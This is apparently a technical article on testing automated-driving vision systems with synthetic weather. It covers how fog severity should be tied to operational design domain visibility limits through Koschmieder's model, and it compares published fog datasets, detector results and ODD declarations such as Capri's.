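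DAIV and SelfOracle failed in the opposite way on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a plain black background. One generator had altered the background of its digits. Of the 93 images on which the assessors agreed, DAIV rejected 65 that the assessors had accepted as digits, and SelfOracle rejected 60 such images.

A transformation may change an image's meaning even if the image remains valid. On average, people confirmed the original digit in only 38% of the valid house-number images. A relation that requires the same output would wrongly report the rest as faults.

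For a driving function, the validator's biggest drawback is its dependence on training images. If developers trained the motorway function almost entirely on clear-weather images, a validator trained on the same images might reject fog at 200 m visibility as unfamiliar. This fog lies inside the ODD, and a test should find such gaps in the training data.

In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) use a classifier that combines 13 image-comparison measures, including SSIM, PSNR, VIF and an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The classifier sends an image pair to a person whenever its confidence is low. The researchers tested it on photographs of South Korean power-line equipment that a company had altered with a generative model to add Canadian fog, rain and snow. People judged only 54% of the 6,493 altered images valid.

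The method reached 96% accuracy on these images when people labelled about a fifth of them, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On a second dataset, built from the CIFAR-10 images in the car experiment, people had to label 82% of the images to reach 99% accuracy, so the method saved little work.

In this study, whether an image is valid depends on the inspection task. One invalid image shows a white-out so dense that even an expert could not look for damage in it. White-outs do happen in Canada, so the image is invalid only because nobody could do the inspection in such weather. For a vehicle, the corresponding decision is whether it should drive in a white-out at all, and that decision belongs in the ODD.

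### Matching photographs of real weather

Testers can also compare synthetic weather with photographs of real weather. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) did this for a benchmark of software that counts people in crowds. It compared photographs labelled as rainy or snowy, taken from an existing collection, with clear ones to find image statistics that separate the two. It kept contrast and saturation for rain, and luminance and saturation for snow. Each of the three severity levels had to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on the relevant statistic.

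This is a better basis for severity limits than round numbers because it excludes rain that is paler or more colourful than nearly all photographed rain. However, Hasan and Peng point out that it checks only selected features of appearance and does not establish that models would rank the same way in real weather. The settings that define each level, such as the number, length and opacity of the streaks, also have no equivalent rainfall rate in millimetres per hour.

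The percentiles also describe the photographs in the collection rather than the rain a vehicle will encounter. If people seldom photograph crowds in a cloudburst, the 90th percentile may correspond to moderate rain. Even with a perfectly representative sample, the range would exclude the top and bottom tenth of the real photographs, whether or not a given ODD permits the rain in them. A developer could improve on this by recording rainfall alongside the images, but that would mean measuring the weather directly.

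### Where human recognition and the ODD disagree

The same image can lead to opposite results under the human rule and an ODD. Suppose the motorway function is used in fog with an MOR of 100 m, below its ODD limit of 150 m, and a car stands 30 m ahead. The car keeps about 41% of its contrast, and most people would probably recognise it at a glance. If the detector misses the car, the miss counts as a failure under the human rule but not under the ODD. The miss can still be useful to know about, since the detector has done worse than people would.

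Suppose the MOR is exactly 150 m and a pedestrian in grey clothing stands 70 m ahead. She keeps about a quarter of her contrast and is small in the image, and most participants miss her when they see it for 200 ms. The image is then beyond the severity limit based on human recognition, so the detector does not have to find her under that limit. But the ODD includes this fog, so if the detector misses her, the miss must count as an error.

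The ODD should take precedence in this second case, because the 200 ms limit has little to do with driving. The researchers chose it to compare people and networks fairly. A car at 80 km/h travels only about 4 m in that time, so a driver can look at the pedestrian for longer and watch her against a changing background, and the software can use many camera frames. If people could not find her even with unlimited time, that would raise doubts about the declared fog limit as well as the detector.

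Both papers from the group recognize that a transformation's importance can depend on operating conditions. Hu and colleagues sampled each transformation's parameters evenly, but note that heavy snow may matter less for cars in the tropics. Shen and colleagues suggest giving heavy snow more weight for systems in the Arctic. Such weighting changes how much a condition contributes to an average. An ODD limit is stricter, since snow that the ODD excludes should not contribute at all.

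### The question behind each limit

A tester can use several of these limits together, as long as each one decides only the question it can answer.

| Limit | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Human-tolerated range | Does the software get worse where people at a glance do not? |
| SSIM or PSNR cut-off | How much has the picture changed as a whole? |
| Autoencoder check | Does the picture resemble the training images? |
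| Classifier trained on human labels | Would the people who labelled the examples accept the picture? |
| Percentiles of real-weather photographs | Does the synthetic weather look like the photographed weather on the chosen statistics? |
| ODD limit | Is the vehicle designed to drive in these conditions? |

For the motorway function, a failure should count against the system only if the transformation's severity is within the ODD limit. A person or a learned check could then identify images that the transformation has spoiled, such as the one with the painted-over pedestrian. The human-tolerated range is better suited to comparing a detector with people.

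Limits measured in the image also have to be reset for each kind of image. Hu and colleagues found that random subsets of their ImageNet data gave consistent results, and they expect a threshold to hold for new images of the same kind, such as road scenes from one area taken with similar cameras. A threshold does not hold for other datasets. For JPEG compression, it was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Ghobari and colleagues warn that cut-offs for VIF and reconstruction error may not carry over either, because the scores vary considerably between datasets.

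A developer who replaces the motorway function's camera with one of much lower resolution would therefore have to repeat the experiment with human participants. The 150 m fog limit would still mean the same thing, although the new camera might no longer be good enough to use at that limit.

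## When a transformed image lies inside the operational design domain

To apply an ODD limit, a tester needs a rule that places each follow-up image inside or outside the domain. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique state such a rule formally in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They treat the ODD as a collection of conditions on infrastructure, environment, operating constraints, time and connectivity, and define the set of admissible images as

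I_ODD = { x ∈ I | V(x, c) = true for every condition c in the ODD }

Here I is the set of all camera images, and V is a compliance check that takes an image and one condition and returns true or false. Their metamorphic relation covers only pairs in which both images pass the check:

MR_ODD ⊆ { (x, S(x), x′, S(x′)) | x, x′ ∈ I_ODD and R(x, S(x), x′, S(x′)) = true }

The source image is x, the follow-up image is x′, and S(x) is the system's output for x. R is the requirement on the outputs, for instance that two steering angles differ by at most a set tolerance.

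A pair can be missing from this set because its outputs break the requirement R, which points to a fault, or because one of its images fails the compliance check, in which case the pair provides no evidence about the system inside its ODD. Test reports should distinguish between these cases.

### The snow test

Zhang and colleagues made their follow-up images with Stable Diffusion XL, a generative model that can redraw a picture to match a text description. One relation changed the background, another added snow and another narrowed the lane. None of these changes altered the lane's direction, so the tested steering network's output should have stayed within a tolerance. The test images came from the Udacity driving simulator and included 196 crashes. The researchers scored each relation on how well its violations predicted those crashes.

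The snow relation did best. It predicted 141 of the 196 crashes, a true positive rate of 0.719, and raised 72 false alarms, for a precision of 0.662. The highest precision among the older methods was 0.371, for one of SelfOracle's autoencoders. This comparison favors the snow relation, because it was tested on only 480 cases without a crash and the autoencoder was tested on 2,848. The autoencoder raised a false alarm in about 6% of its crash-free cases, against 15% for the snow relation. With the same false alarm rate on 480 crash-free cases, the autoencoder's precision would have been about 0.78.

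None of these figures measures whether the snowy images were inside an ODD. Zhang and colleagues write that V verifies compliance with a condition, but they do not say what it measures. Their image-generation algorithm calls a validation function on the finished picture and tries again if the picture fails, but they do not specify what the function does. The transformation strength of 0.2 and guidance scale of 10 that they report are settings of the generative model. In Khastgir's taxonomy, snow counts as heavy once it reduces visibility below 500 m, and a strength of 0.2 does not show whether visibility in an image is above or below that distance.

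### From severity to a physical quantity

The compliance check needs a measurement behind it. For each condition c, let q_c(s, x) be the physical quantity, with its unit, in the follow-up image made from source x at severity s, and let A_c be the values that the ODD allows. Then

V(x′, c) = true exactly when q_c(s, x) is in A_c

and the permitted region for the source image is

P(x) = { s | q_c(s, x) is in A_c for every condition c in the ODD }

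The severity s is a single number for one transformation and a list of numbers for several.

For fog and the invented motorway function, the quantity is the MOR in metres, and the allowed values are 150 m and above. The conversion from visibility to fog density takes some derivation, but one consequence is enough to show why the region depends on the source image. Haze already in the photograph and fog added by the tester both remove light, and their effects combine as

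1/MOR_follow-up = 1/MOR_source + 1/MOR_added

If the source image has an MOR of 3,000 m, the tester can add fog that would reduce the MOR to 158 m on its own. If the source is hazy, with an MOR of 300 m, the added fog can be only about half as dense, equivalent to an MOR of 300 m on its own. A source image with an MOR of 120 m is already outside the ODD, so its permitted region is empty.

Darkening works in a similar way, ignoring the camera's automatic exposure. Halving the light leaves a scene lit at 40,000 lux well above Khastgir's daytime threshold of 2,000 lux, but it reduces a scene lit at 3,000 lux to 1,500 lux, which no longer counts as day. A tester who sets one maximum severity for a whole dataset will either leave part of the usable range untested on clear, bright images or take hazy and dim ones out of the ODD.

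The tester needs a record of the conditions in which the camera took the source image, even though V in the published definition receives only an image. A single frame does not show the vehicle's speed, and the rainfall rate is hard to estimate from it. For conditions that the transformation does not change, such as road type, q_c returns the recorded value.

The transformation's severity also has to be in the same unit as the limit in the declaration. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) distinguishes describing weather by its physical properties, such as the amount of water falling, from describing it by its effect, such as visibility. Physical properties relate more directly to what happens to the sensors, but visibility is easier to understand and more often available in records and forecasts. Khastgir's taxonomy uses both, with rain measured in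 millimetres per hour and snow by visibility as a person would judge it. A snow transformation that only counts the flakes it draws cannot be compared with a visibility limit.

In *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*, Hsiang and Chen (2024) tested object detectors in simulated fog with visibility from 200 m down to 20 m, and in rain of 43 to 55 mm/h. On highway scenes, their detector's average precision was 93.1 in clear air, 88.5 at 200 m, 84.4 at 170 m, 82.3 at 140 m and 39.4 at 20 m. If visibility equals MOR, only the fog results at 200 m and 170 m fall within the motorway function's operational design domain, and none of the rain results do. Hsiang and Chen concentrated their additional fog training on visibilities of 20 to 50 m, where accuracy fell fastest, but this function should not be driving in those conditions.

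With a generative model, the tester cannot calculate the quantity from the severity and has to estimate it from the finished picture. The estimate will have an error, so the tester has to add a margin to the limit. If the estimated MOR can be up to 20% too high, only images with an estimate of at least 180 m are certain to meet the 150 m limit.

### Four properties of a follow-up image

Being inside the ODD is easy to confuse with being realistic or being a fair test. Those depend on whether the scene in a follow-up image is physically possible, whether the vehicle's own camera could record such a picture, and whether the correct output is the same as for the source image. An image can have any of these properties and lack another, as these examples show.

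| Follow-up image | Physically possible | Recordable by this camera | Inside the ODD | Same correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast sky pasted over a road with sharp sun shadows | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Motion blur from a 100 ms exposure, for a camera limited to 20 ms | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Fog with an MOR of 50 m, car 20 m ahead | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Light rain added, for a function with a lower speed limit in rain | yes | yes | yes | no |

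An overcast sky has no breaks in the cloud, so no direct sunlight can cast the shadows in the image. The image still passes the compliance check because the motorway function's ODD allows both daylight and an overcast sky, and the check tests each condition separately. The blurred image also passes because the ODD limits the vehicle's speed but not exposure time.

The car keeps about 30% of its contrast in the fog, and a good detector should find it, although the meteorological optical range (MOR) is below the 150 m limit.

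Whether the output should change depends on the task as well as the image. Khastgir's system, for example, has a limit of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain, so a vehicle travelling at 40 mph stays inside its ODD when rain is added. If the tester checks the highest speed the software allows, the rain changes the correct answer from 70 to 40 mph, and correct software would fail a relation that requires identical outputs. If the tester instead checks whether the software finds a pedestrian, the correct answer is the same with and without rain.

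The compliance check cannot replace the other checks. The tester also has to establish the correct output before counting a failure against the system. Images that are impossible, or that the camera could not record, can still expose a weakness, such as a detector that relies on shadows to find cars, but they are poor evidence that the vehicle would fail on a real road within its ODD.

### Conditional and combined limits

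Real ODD declarations include conditions that limit several quantities together, and real weather changes several quantities at once. A tester therefore cannot treat the limits as independent and combine any allowed fog density with any allowed rainfall.

A limit may depend on another condition. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an automotive standards association, proposes a machine-readable language for ODDs and gives the example of a system that may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. Suppose the motorway function has the same rule and its developer defines heavy fog as an MOR below 300 m. If the source image comes from a vehicle travelling at 70 km/h, the tester can reduce the MOR to 300 m and no further. At 35 km/h, the tester can reduce it to 150 m. If the tester also varies the speed, the permitted combinations of speed and MOR form an L-shaped region.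 The ODD includes 80 km/h at 400 m and 40 km/h at 200 m, but not 80 km/h at 200 m, even though the declaration contains both values.

ASAM expresses such rules as logical statements (if the fog is heavy, the speed is at most 40 km/h), which a program can evaluate as true or false. In the definition of the permitted region, a single set A of allowed combinations then takes the place of the separate sets A_c:

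P(x) = { s | q(s, x) is in A }

where q(s, x) lists all the relevant quantities together.

Rain also reduces visibility, so a single rain setting can affect both the rainfall limit and the fog limit. Hsiang and Chen pair their lower rainfall range with a visibility of 200 to 300 m and their higher range with 100 to 200 m. Suppose that rain of 10 mm/h alone would reduce the MOR to 2,000 m. If a tester adds it to fog with an MOR of 155 m, the combined MOR is about 144 m. The motorway function's ODD allows this rain and this fog separately, but not together.

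Detectors can also perform much worse under two disturbances than under one. Hsiang and Chen trained a detector on clean city images and tested it with fog, pixel noise and raindrops on the lens. Its average precision was 68.3 on images with one disturbance and 40.8 on images with two. Training on pairs of disturbances raised the second score to 59.7. These pairs included fog with a visibility of 42.5 m or less, so the results do not show how a detector handles light fog with light rain. Khastgir advises developers to consider combinations such as heavy rainfall and a strong breeze. A developer who finds that a combination inside the intended ODD weakens the detector can declare a joint limit on those conditions.

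Other combinations are physically impossible, even if no ODD rule excludes them. A declaration may allow both rain and dry roads, but an open road does not stay dry in steady rain of 10 mm/h. A tester who draws rain streaks over a dry road should therefore either make the road look wet or discard the image.

For video, the tester should check the conditions frame by frame. Connected Places Catapult describes a vehicle that may not turn right at roundabouts. A search that rejects every scenario containing both a right turn and a roundabout would wrongly reject one in which the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and later left at a roundabout. Labels on a whole clip can cause the same mistake. A clip labelled "rain" and "motorway" may still be inside an ODD that excludes motorways in rain, if the rain stopped before the vehicle reached the motorway.

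### The Capri declaration and fog

Khastgir reproduces the ODD declaration for the Capri project's trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It allows rain up to 10 mm/h, wind up to 15 m/s and light or moderate snow, by day or night. The declaration has no entry for fog, although the taxonomy has one. If a tester adds fog with an MOR of 200 m to a photograph of a pedestrian in the park, whether the new image is inside the ODD depends on how the tester reads the missing entry.

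Connected Places Catapult calls a declaration restrictive if it lists what is allowed and excludes everything else, and permissive if it lists what is forbidden and allows everything else. It considers the restrictive form consistent with the standard definition of an ODD, because developers are unlikely to have designed a system specifically for a condition they did not foresee. Under the permissive form, it is undefined whether a condition missing from the taxonomy itself is inside the ODD.

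The Capri ODD has no entry for fog, and neither way of reading that omission gives a fog limit in metres. If it means that fog is permitted, the ODD includes fog of any density, and the detector would be at fault for missing a pedestrian whom nobody could see at a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 5 m. If it means that fog is excluded, even the faintest mist is outside the ODD. Some haze is nearly always present, so the tester would still need a threshold below which it does not count.

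The wording suggests that unlisted conditions are excluded, since the listed ones appear in sentences that begin with "we allow". A checklist for the same trial partly supports this reading. The sentences omit icy and flooded surfaces, potholes, ruts and loose ground, and the checklist marks all of these "No". But the sentences also omit lanes, signs and road edges, which the checklist marks "Not applicable". Fog resembles this second group because the sentences omit the whole attribute, yet it can hardly be inapplicable to an outdoor trial in London. The checklist has no weather entries that could settle the question. It also allows snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", whereas the sentences allow both without restriction.

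A strict rule that excludes everything unmentioned would also rule out too much. The sentences do not mention buildings, vegetation or the vehicle's own speed, all of which are in the taxonomy, so the vehicle would be outside its ODD near any building or tree and would have no permitted speed. ASAM recommends the restrictive form as the general default but advises developers to state numerical attributes such as lane width in either case, because a quantity cannot simply be included or excluded. The same reasoning applies to fog, which varies in density.

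The result can also depend on what counts as a mention. Khastgir requires a stakeholder who declares an ODD at a higher level of the taxonomy to comply with all the attributes below it, even those not mentioned. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, similarly treats an attribute as outside the ODD unless the declaration mentions it, but includes all the unmentioned sub-attributes of any attribute that is mentioned. Capri's weather limits appear under the heading "Environmental". Fog is inside the ODD if this heading counts as a mention, and outside if only the sentences below it count. The second reading seems more natural because a heading does not permit anything.

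Capri's developers may also not have thought of visibility as part of the ODD. The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure, transport and mobility (DGITM, 2022) lists visibility among the conditions that only some approaches use to define the ODD.

ISO's abstract for the current international standard, ISO 34503:2023, contains no rule for attributes that a declaration leaves out. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), which draws on the ISO taxonomy, adopts the restrictive form rather than the permissive one. This design choice does not establish what the ISO standard requires. Developers can avoid the problem by adding the missing attribute to the declaration. ASAM's *OpenODD* (2025), the standard that followed the concept paper, supports explicit rules for both inclusion and exclusion.

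A tester could estimate Capri's fog limit from its snow limit. The snow limit is moderate snow, which Khastgir's classification defines as visibility between 500 m and 1 km, so the vehicle should cope with visibility of 500 m in snow. Applying the same figure to fog would put the image with an MOR of 200 m outside the ODD. But fog droplets and snowflakes affect a camera differently, and the snow classes rely on a person's estimate of visibility, so the figure is only a guess until the developer confirms it.

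When it is unclear whether the ODD includes a condition, the safer assumption depends on how the ODD is used. Connected Places Catapult points out the danger of wrongly including a condition when the ODD determines where a vehicle may drive, and of wrongly excluding one when it determines what to test. Capri's operator should therefore keep the vehicle out of fog. The tester should still run the foggy images, but should not count missed pedestrians against the detector until the developer supplies a visibility limit in metres.

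## Converting visibility limits into fog density

Once a developer has declared a visibility limit in metres, the tester has to convert it into a setting for the fog transformation. The camera fog in FogDrive and several similar datasets comes from one formula, based on a law that the meteorologist Koschmieder established in 1924. The tester can calculate the formula's single density parameter from the declared limit.

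### Koschmieder's image model

For each pixel, the formula mixes light from the scene with light from the fog:

I = J·t + A(1 − t)

t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of the pixel in the source image, and I is its brightness in the follow-up image. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog itself, which comes from daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera. The transmission t is the share of the light from an object that reaches the camera directly. It depends on the distance d in metres from the camera to the object, and on the extinction coefficient β, the rate per metre at which the fog removes light from a beam.

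Close to the lens, t is almost 1 and the pixel hardly changes. Far away, t approaches 0 and the pixel approaches the brightness of the fog. Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = t(J − A), so the difference between an object and the fog is multiplied by t. At a transmission of 0.37, a pedestrian keeps 37% of her contrast with the fog.

The value of A also matters, because a grey coat about as bright as the fog nearly vanishes where a black coat would still stand out. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, based their values of A on more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, average brightness was about 0.64 in one dataset and 0.86 in the other, with little difference between red, green and blue. Their tool, Clear2Fog, estimates A from the most distant parts of each source image, limits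 it to this range and uses the same value for all three colours so that a blue sky doesn't produce blue fog. In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the tool's images to those of an established method 93% of the time, but they were judging realism, and fog that looks realistic can still have the wrong density.

The formula applies to amounts of light, but ordinary image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale. The earlier PSNR example applied the formula directly to pixel values, and fog at the 150 m limit raised a road surface's value from 60 to 148. Converting the pixel values to amounts of light first and back afterwards, with the common sRGB encoding, gives about 166. Two tools set to the same β can therefore produce visibly different fog if only one of them does this conversion.

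### The 5% and 2% thresholds

The MOR is the distance over which the air reduces a light beam to 5% of its original flux, so t = 0.05 when d equals the MOR:

0.05 = exp(−β · MOR)

β = ln(1/0.05) / MOR = 2.996 / MOR

Many papers round this to 3/MOR. For the motorway function's limit of 150 m, β is about 0.020 per metre.

The 5% figure comes from the assumption that a person needs a contrast of at least 5% to see an object. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, defines daytime visibility as the greatest distance at which a person can see and recognise a black object against the horizon. In Koschmieder's model, the object's contrast with the horizon at any distance equals the transmission, so an observer with this 5% threshold loses sight of the object at the MOR.

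Koschmieder proposed a contrast threshold of 2%, and others have proposed values from 0.77% to 20%. The aviation standard is 5% because pilots look for runway markings, which contrast much less with the ground than a black object does with the sky. Drivers have a similar problem when looking for a pedestrian against a grey road.

With the 2% threshold, the conversion becomes β = ln(50)/V = 3.912/V, where V is the stated visibility. The fog is then about 30% denser for the same number of metres. For a stated visibility of 150 m, the two formulas give these transmissions:

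| Distance to the object | β = 2.996/150 m | β = 3.912/150 m |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Fog generated with the 2% formula for a visibility of 150 m has an MOR of only 115 m. A tester who used it for the motorway function would penalise the detector for failures in fog that the ODD excludes.

Panwar and colleagues use the 5% threshold, as do Mohamed and Huang, but the 2% threshold still appears in reference works. IALA, the international body for lighthouses and other marine navigation aids, calls the visibility at 2% "meteorological range" in its dictionary entry *Meteorological Visibility*. The American Meteorological Society's *Meteorological range* defines the same term with 5%. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, the United States has also used 5.5%, which would make the constant 2.900.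 A developer can avoid the ambiguity by declaring the limit as an MOR. This also makes the limit easy to compare with weather data, because the sensors at most British weather stations measure MOR, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*.

Testers should also check published values of β against the formula. Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception*, added fog to South African dashcam footage to train networks that restore damaged images. They state a visibility of 100 m and calculate the coefficient as −ln(0.05)/100 m ≈ 0.0375, but the correct result is 0.030. Their value does not match the stated distance under either convention, since it corresponds to an MOR of 80 m or to a visibility of 104 m at the 2% threshold. It is unclear whether their software used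 the formula or the printed number. The difference may hardly matter for training a restoration network, but the same 25% error in a test at the motorway function's 150 m limit would reduce the simulated visibility to 120 m.

### Visibility and speed

Whether an MOR of 150 m is a sensible limit depends on how far ahead the vehicle has to see. Suppose the vehicle takes 1 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². These are round numbers for illustration. At speed v, in metres per second, the stopping distance is

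v · 1 s + v² / (2 · 5 m/s²)

At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s), the vehicle travels 22 m before it starts to brake and 49 m while braking, about 72 m in total. In fog at the visibility limit, the transmission at 72 m is 0.24, so the detector must detect a pedestrian whose contrast is reduced by about three quarters.

At 130 km/h, the stopping distance is about 167 m, longer than the 150 m MOR. The pedestrian would keep less than 4% of her contrast at the point where the vehicle has to react. A visibility limit of 150 m is therefore incomplete without a speed limit. Khastgir allows for this by letting the maximum speed in an ODD depend on the weather.

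A developer could require the same transmission of 0.24 at the stopping distance in every fog density. With the braking assumptions above, the maximum speeds would be:

| MOR | Maximum speed |
|---|---|
| 300 m | 119 km/h |
| 200 m | 95 km/h |
| 150 m | 80 km/h |
| 100 m | 63 km/h |
| 50 m | 40 km/h |

The speeds fall more slowly than the MOR because braking distance grows with the square of speed. They also depend heavily on the road surface. If the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 105 m to stop from 80 km/h, and the transmission at that distance is 0.12. The calculation also leaves no margin for fog that thickens while a driver is taking over.

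The test set also needs source images with pedestrians about 72 m away, the stopping distance from 80 km/h. At 20 m, the transmission in fog at the limit is still 0.67, so excellent results on images that show pedestrians only at that distance would not show whether the vehicle can stop in time.

### Haze already in the source image

The rule for combining fog with existing haze follows from the same model. If haze has already reduced the light from an object by a factor t₁, and the tester adds fog with transmission t₂, the object's remaining share is t₁ · t₂. Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so the extinction coefficients add up:

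β_follow-up = β_source + β_added

This is exact only if the haze and the added fog have the same brightness A.

Suppose the source image has an MOR of 500 m, or a β of 0.006 per metre. The motorway function's limit is 0.020 per metre, so the tester can add at most 0.014, which on its own would give an MOR of about 214 m. A tester who ignored the existing haze and added fog with an MOR of 150 m would end up with an MOR of 115 m.

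Source images often come with no record of the visibility when they were taken. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km, so an image correctly labelled as free of fog could still have an MOR of just over 1,000 m. Adding fog with an MOR of at least about 177 m keeps every such image inside the ODD, but the clearest images then never reach the ODD's visibility limit.

### Published fog levels and the 150 m limit

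Converting visibility at the 5% threshold puts the levels in published fog datasets on both sides of the motorway function's limit, as shown below. The entries for Foggy Cityscapes and Multifog KITTI, two older datasets made from street photographs, come from the dataset comparison by Panwar and colleagues. The fusion study, *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues, 2026), combines a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

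| Dataset | At or above 150 m | Below 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| FogDrive | 165 m | 100, 50 m |
| Clear2Fog, mixed training set | 300, 200, 150 m | 100, 50 m |
| Fusion study | none | 75, 50, 30 m |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 600, 300, 150 m | none |
| Multifog KITTI | none | 20 to 80 m |

Fog levels set at exactly 150 m can fall below that limit. In Foggy Cityscapes, that level has a β of 0.02, which gives an MOR of 149.8 m, so a strict compliance check would reject it. This small difference comes from rounding, but haze already in the photographs has a larger effect. If the air in a source photograph had an MOR of 3,000 m, adding fog at 150 m would reduce the MOR to 143 m. FogDrive avoids this problem because its clear scenes are simulated and contain no unrecorded haze.

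The choice of fog levels also affects how good a detector appears. Panwar and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on clear images and tested it at all three fog levels. Its mean average precision fell from 0.692 in clear air to 0.561 at 165 m visibility, 0.459 at 100 m and 0.272 at 50 m. The average over the three fog levels is 0.431, but only the 165 m result is relevant to an ODD with a 150 m visibility limit, and even that result includes the night scenes.

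A detector that Panwar and colleagues trained on fog at 165 m scored 0.693 there, the same as the original detector in clear air. So at that density, the loss came mostly from the training data, and a developer can fix it. Using software to remove fog from the images before detection helped less, and the best method recovered only a third to a half of the loss across the three levels.

Venkatachalam and colleagues tested pedestrian detection only in clear air and in fog with visibility of 75 m or less, so none of their fog results lie inside the motorway function's ODD. Their fog levels would suit a slower vehicle. At 40 km/h, the stopping distance under the assumptions above is about 23 m, and at an MOR of 50 m the transmission at that distance is about 0.24.

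### Distances and patchy fog

The formula needs the true distance to every object in the image. A simulator provides these distances, but for a photograph the tester usually has to estimate them.

Mohamed and Huang compared two ways of estimating distances on KITTI, a collection of street scenes with lidar measurements. Filling the gaps between the lidar points gave an average relative error of about 5%, while Depth Pro, which uses only the photograph, gave about 15%. They still chose Depth Pro because the first method placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 m away, which would have left the sky clear above a foggy road.

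An error in distance has the same effect as an error in density, since the transmission depends only on the product βd. If Depth Pro places a pedestrian 15% too far away, fog set to an MOR of 150 m obscures her as much as fog at 130 m would, which is outside the ODD. A tester can allow for errors of this size by setting the fog no denser than an MOR of about 173 m. Errors for individual objects can be larger, since about a fifth of Depth Pro's estimates were off by more than roughly 25%.

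Mots'oehli and colleagues used a much cruder estimate. They set the distance to 160 m at the top of the image and decreased it steadily to zero at the bottom, regardless of what the picture shows. For a level camera 1.2 m above a flat road, like the one at the front of FogDrive's simulated car, this rule assigns distances of 73 to 83 m to a pedestrian 15 m away and 79 to 80 m to one 100 m away. In fog with a nominal MOR of 150 m, both pedestrians would have a transmission of about 0.2, although the correct values are 0.74 and 0.14, so no single visibility in metres describes such an image.

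The conversion also requires uniform fog. Suppose a pedestrian stands 70 m away, and the first half of the path has an MOR of 300 m and the second half 100 m. Transmission along the path is 0.25, the same as in uniform fog with an MOR of 150 m, but a visibility sensor on the vehicle would measure 300 m and one beside the pedestrian would measure 100 m. An ODD limit for patchy fog therefore has to specify where the visibility applies. Fixed weather instruments also measure the air in only one place and, as WMO notes, rely on the assumption that the extinction coefficient does not change with distance.

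Mots'oehli and colleagues also offer a patchy version of their fog, in which β varies across the image while its average stays within 5% of the chosen value. A tester using this version should calculate the transmission for the pedestrian specifically, because the average over the image can be within the ODD even when the pedestrian is behind the thickest patch.

Koschmieder's law also assumes uniform illumination along the line of sight, which is reasonable for fog in daylight but not at night, when headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly. Panwar and colleagues apply the same formula to their night scenes, so visibility in metres is a less reliable guide to difficulty there. The distance at which a person can see a lamp at night depends on the lamp's intensity and the other light reaching the eye as well as on the MOR, so a tail light can remain visible when an unlit pedestrian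 at the same distance is not.

### Lidar and radar

A visibility limit for a camera does not carry over to the vehicle's other sensors. Khastgir notes that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light.

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the fraction that survives is exp(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α is the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength. If α equals the camera's β of 0.020, the transmission for an object 50 m away is 0.37 for the camera and 0.14 for the lidar. Droplets also reflect some of the pulse back to the sensor, which can create false points close to the vehicle.

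The camera formula uses β for extinction, but Mohamed and Huang, following earlier work on lidar, write extinction as α = 3/MOR and use β = 0.046/MOR for the light that the fog reflects back. A tester who copied their β into the camera formula would produce fog that is too thin by a factor of about 65.

Venkatachalam and colleagues measured how much more fog degrades pedestrian detection from lidar than from cameras. They added fog to matching camera images and lidar scans from KITTI and ran a separate detector on each. Both detectors were trained only on clear-weather data.

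| Visibility | Camera, average precision | Lidar, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 75 m | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 50 m | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 30 m | 0.37 | 0.20 |

At a visibility of 30 m, the camera detector lost 14% of its clear-weather score and the lidar detector lost 56%. The camera result is surprisingly good compared with FogDrive, where the detector trained on clear images lost 61% at 50 m, against 9% here. FogDrive counts vehicles up to 100 m away, so distance probably explains part of the gap, but the two studies also used different objects, images and fog models. Giving visibility in metres makes the fog comparable between studies, but the detection tasks can still differ in difficulty.

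Automotive radar, by contrast, loses almost no signal to fog, because its wavelength is about 4 mm and fog droplets are at most about 0.04 mm across. Panwar and colleagues therefore left their radar data unchanged at all three fog levels. If the motorway function also used radar, a fog test at a fixed MOR would be hard for its camera but trivial for its radar.

### Measurements in fog chambers

In a fog chamber, researchers can place a target at a known distance and measure the visibility while the cameras record. The results do not depend on Koschmieder's model, so researchers can use them to check synthetic fog.

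Fadl, Schön and colleagues, in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, filled a test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, with fog until visibility was about 8 m, then recorded for about ten minutes as visibility rose to 100 m. They repeated this with the targets at ten distances from 5 to 50 m. They ran two detectors, YOLO11 and DETR, on some of the images and reported the confidence score, which is the detector's estimate of how likely a detection is to be correct. Some of their results for a pedestrian dummy appear below, with the transmission calculated from the 5% threshold.

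| Measured visibility | Distance | Transmission | YOLO11 confidence | DETR confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air | 50 m | about 1 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 100 m | 20 m | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 30 m | 10 m | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 10 m | 10 m | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

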